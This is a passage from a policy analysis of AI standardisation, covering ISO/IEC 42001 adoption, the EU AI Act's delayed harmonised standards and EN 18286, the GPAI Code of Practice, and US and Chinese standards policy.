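These companies are not typical. The experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that adoption of international AI standards is generally low and that ISO/IEC 42001 is an exception. Roberts and Ziosi also found no public dataset on who is adopting which standards. That makes it hard to compare AI standards with Cihon's precedents in information security and environmental management, for which he had certificate counts. Those precedents also had many more years to spread.

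The interviewees blamed weak incentives and too many competing documents. Industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, government institutes and the benchmark developer MLCommons publish guidance that works much like a standard, and they often publish it faster than standards bodies do. Certifying a language model is awkward because the model keeps changing, so a certificate may soon lose its value. Some interviewees therefore thought it better to certify the organisation, which ISO/IEC 42001 allows.

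Roberts and Ziosi also identify a weakness in Cihon's expectation that large customers would demand that suppliers follow standards, as big retailers have done in other industries. Companies in every sector buy access to the same few general-purpose models. No single customer dominates this market the way a big retailer dominates its suppliers, so few buyers can insist on a certificate.

### Whether laboratories joined the committees

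Participation has grown since Cihon complained of empty seats. By 2025, SC 42 had 45 participating member countries, about twice as many as in January 2019, and 25 observers. The Partnership on AI now has a liaison to the ISO/IEC committees on AI, as Cihon recommended, and so does MLCommons.

Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that some large technology companies have become very influential by placing experts on several national committees at once, which lets them shape several countries' positions in a system where each country has one vote. Cihon had cited Microsoft's use of this tactic in the 2000s, to get its Open XML document format through ISO, as proof of what one motivated company could achieve. The example is less encouraging for groups with fewer resources. One interviewee contrasted corporate experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle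 to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

Interviewees said, however, that several of the laboratories building the most advanced models, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards work and had no tradition of taking part. This evidence rests on insiders' impressions, because standards bodies publish little about who drafts what, and Roberts and Ziosi studied only standards on fairness in language models. Still, the explanation they heard fits Cihon's theory well. Internet companies needed common standards for their products to work at all, whereas a language model works without an international safety standard. The laboratories have instead put their effort into quicker and less formal bodies.

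Roberts and Ziosi would accept much of that division of labour. They want ISO and IEC to concentrate on management practices and well-understood problems, and to partner with the newer institutions that develop detailed tests for advanced models. Cihon had already suggested that early trials of a safety standard for research might go better outside SC 42, but he expected the results to move into the formal system later. Moving them requires people who know both AI research and formal standard-setting, and a laboratory that stays out of the committees will have few such people.

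## AI standards in European law, US policy and frontier safety, 2023 to 2026

Companies are not legally required to follow ISO/IEC 42001. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is the fullest test so far of Cihon's idea that legislation can give voluntary standards force. The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan.

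### How EU law gives standards force

Since 1985, EU product laws have tended to state essential requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. The AI Act does the same. For instance, it requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate without saying how to measure accuracy. The Commission, the EU's executive, asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in such details through a joint committee called JTC 21.

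A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested, checked against the law and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that its own method meets those requirements.

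Following a harmonised standard is still voluntary, but the presumption of conformity it brings is a more dependable reward than a better reputation or a lower insurance premium. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so a standard on record-keeping doesn't help a company show that it meets the rules on human oversight.

### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

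The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, so the committee started work while the law's text could still change. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed both the first deadline, in April 2025, and the August deadline that the Commission set when it revised the request that June.

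In February 2026, the European Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier. The officials had found fault with the drafts' level of technical detail, their scope and the way they fitted together.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the development of standards (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). One measure allowed them to publish a standard straight after a successful public consultation, without the usual final vote.

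In May 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the high-risk duties, and gave the missing standards as one of its reasons. The duties for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Cihon had hoped that law would strengthen standards, but in this case their absence contributed to a delay that weakened the law, at least temporarily.

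According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October. The other harmonised standards were still in development that month.

### EN 18286 and why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

EN 18286 sets out how providers of AI systems should establish and maintain a quality management system, with controls and documentation covering a product's whole life (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires such a system from every provider of high-risk AI.

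The company in the earlier example, which sells software for ranking job applications, might already have a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared that standard with Article 17's requirements and found several gaps.

| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
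| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for the process, with controls the company can select |
| Systems and procedures for managing data | Controls the company can select |
| Monitoring of products after they go on the market | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and the bodies that assess products | Nothing |

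A supplement could have filled these gaps, but the Commission also found "foundational differences" between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act in how they understand risk and in what their management systems are for, and ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and the organisation decides how much to accept, whereas the Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore follow ISO/IEC 42001 and still accept risks that the law does not allow.

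This is a setback for Cihon's hope that an international standard would spread the same practices across countries. A company that sells worldwide may now want both documents, and BSI presents EN 18286 as an addition, not a replacement. The WTO's trade rules would probably not have prevented this, because they make an exception for inappropriate standards.

EN 18286 is also a process standard. It can require the company to test its ranking software, but it sets no minimum accuracy for the rankings. The standards still in development, on matters such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging, will do more to determine how safe a product has to be. Until December 2027, the company also has no legal duty that the standard would help it meet.

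### Whether the process is too slow

EN 18286 took about three years and five months from request to citation. That was faster than the 2024 average of 6.1 years for harmonised standards, according to figures that CEN-CENELEC cite from a Commission evaluation. But it was much longer than the original deadline allowed, which was less than two years.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average standard-setting time from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) lists the main changes: clearer deadlines, more use of specifications written elsewhere, and a role for other standards organisations. The Commission would also clarify when it can use "common specifications", which it adopts itself when suitable standards are missing. It had told the Ombudsman in February that it had no plans to adopt them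 for AI but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

CEN and CENELEC agree that six years is too long, but they point out that the Commission causes some of the delay. Its citation step took 0.9 years in the 2024 figures and 0.7 by 2026. Even if citation were instant, the average would still be more than five years, so most of the saving would have to come from drafting, consultation and voting, the stages where outsiders can influence the text.

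In their December 2026 *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, the small-business groups SBS, SMEunited and EBC welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small firms.

### Who writes the standards

In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, argues that private bodies full of technology-company experts are writing rules with legal status behind closed doors. Euronews (2025) reported the group's finding that 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, while 9 per cent represented civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon.

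The Commission's two accounts of who sits on the committee are hard to reconcile. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that most participants came from industry and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In its February 2026 reply, it cited a questionnaire showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The discrepancy may come from how self-employed consultants were counted or from who answered the questionnaire. Outsiders cannot check, because the committee's membership list does not give the experts' employers. The Commission said that even its own officials could see only which national body had appointed each person.

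Civil society has some influence. A small-business organisation, SBS, leads the working group on quality management and risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but that money has to cover all their standards work, from toys to machinery.

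Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name their clients. It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret.

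Secrecy in drafting standards is harder to defend because EU courts treat harmonised standards as part of EU law. In 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to these standards, which weakens the old complaint that people must pay to read rules they have to follow. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited, but not for drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, so the public gains a right to read a standard only after the important choices have been made.

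The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, largely sided with the Commission on accountability. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She credited the Commission with reviewing the substance of standards before approving them and with working to involve civil society, but she also encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open and suggested how. She publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

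CEN and CENELEC had set out their position in a statement attached to the Commission's February reply. Under their rules, working documents should stay within the participating bodies, but anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national member during the public consultation. They said they had gone further than usual for AI, with a public website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. Readers can use these to follow the work, but not to find out who proposed a particular clause or who was paying the proposer.

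*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that some questions do not belong in standards at all, including the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights. Better transparency would not resolve that objection. The objection matters more for AI than for most products, because a committee that decides how much bias a hiring system may show is making a political choice, even if the measurement is technical.

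### Frontier models and the Code of Practice

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. These rules are the part of the law closest to Cihon's concerns about advanced AI, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them.

It relies instead on a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025 with comments from about a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess and reduce risks such as help with biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks and loss of human control.

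Much of the Code resembles a process standard. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which requires a developer to assign four kinds of responsibility. A board might oversee the risks, a senior manager might own each one, a risk officer might support and monitor the managers, and auditors might check that the arrangement works. The developer must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture", the kind of culture Cihon had wanted standards to build. The study draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and focuses on how to divide the responsibilities, because that part of the text most needed clarifying.

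The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, it carries no presumption of conformity. Signing gives a developer a clearer way to show compliance, but less legal certainty than a standard would. The legal duties apply whether or not a developer signs, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

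The European approach therefore applies to frontier companies before a standards committee has finished its work. It does not fully solve the problem Cihon found hardest, because the Act exempts models developed and used only for scientific research.

### Who should write standards for frontier AI

In her 2024 paper, Fort proposed that government AI safety institutes should help write international standards for frontier AI. The United Kingdom and the United States had announced the first of these institutes in November 2023. Fort argued that the institutes had their own technical experts, a mandate to work internationally and the standing to bring companies and researchers together, a combination that national standards bodies seldom have.

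Fort considered three groups that might do the work. The first was the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety by ten countries and the EU. The second would include both the United States and China, and the third would be open to countries worldwide. She thought all three could operate at once, with the institutes keeping them consistent.

The smallest group could probably agree fastest, but it would leave out China, whose developers make some of the most capable models. The group's standards might also fail to count as international under trade law, as the "dolphin-safe" label did. A worldwide group would have a better claim to speak for everyone affected, but it would take longer and its members would have more reasons to disagree.

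Roberts and Ziosi would instead divide the work by subject, leaving management practices to ISO and IEC and detailed model tests to newer institutions. In the Code of Practice, for example, the duties in Commitment 8 resemble long-standing practice in other industries and should not need rewriting whenever a new model appears. A formal committee could reasonably take them over. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is poorly suited to such a committee, because it may be out of date within months and publishing its details could be dangerous.

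There is a tradeoff between speed and legitimacy, but a slow process isn't necessarily legitimate. JTC 21 missed its deadlines and still faced complaints about secrecy and corporate influence. The Code's drafters finished in ten months and consulted far more people than sit on JTC 21. However, the Code lacks international standing because no country outside the EU had a vote on it.

### American and Chinese policy

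Fort's plan depended on the safety institutes continuing to see international safety standards as their job. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. CAISI was still responsible for testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for making voluntary agreements with developers. But under its new mandate it was also to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

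In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that some international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wanted American officials to use those bodies to promote innovation and counter Chinese influence. The goal was not new, since Washington had treated AI standards as a matter of national leadership since 2019. The open hostility to other countries' regulation was a bigger change, and it makes the United States less likely to support an international standard for costly safety measures.

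In February 2026 CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as making purchases or changing software. The initiative supports industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies. It also supports research on agents' security and identity, as well as open protocols that let agents work together. By early 2026 Cihon was leading standards development at CAISI.

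Cihon's theory suggests that companies should readily adopt a common way for agents to exchange information, because it is a network standard. A way to prove whom an agent is acting for has some of the same appeal, since a bank would not want to deal with an agent without knowing whom it represented. Companies are less likely to adopt limits on what an agent may do. If a safeguard makes an agent slower and mainly protects people other than its users, the developer has a reason to leave it out, and CAISI cannot force anyone to include it.

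China publicly supports the established international standards bodies. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for dialogue between national standards bodies, a larger role for ISO, IEC and the UN's International Telecommunication Union, and faster work on standards for safety, industry and ethics. In 2024 its industry ministry and other agencies set a goal of more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026, and of helping to write more than 20 international ones.

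China has been more willing than the United States to make AI standards binding at home. A compulsory national standard has governed the labelling of AI-generated content since September 2025. In 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued another document that sets pass marks for chatbots and similar services. Under it, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should not answer. The document is formally voluntary, but companies use it to prepare for the government's review before launching a service to the public.

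This comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to testing a product directly. However, the risks it covers include political speech that the Chinese government forbids, as well as discrimination and privacy breaches. American and Chinese experts could probably agree on how an agent should identify itself, and perhaps on how to test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. They are unlikely to agree on a general list of what a model must refuse to say.
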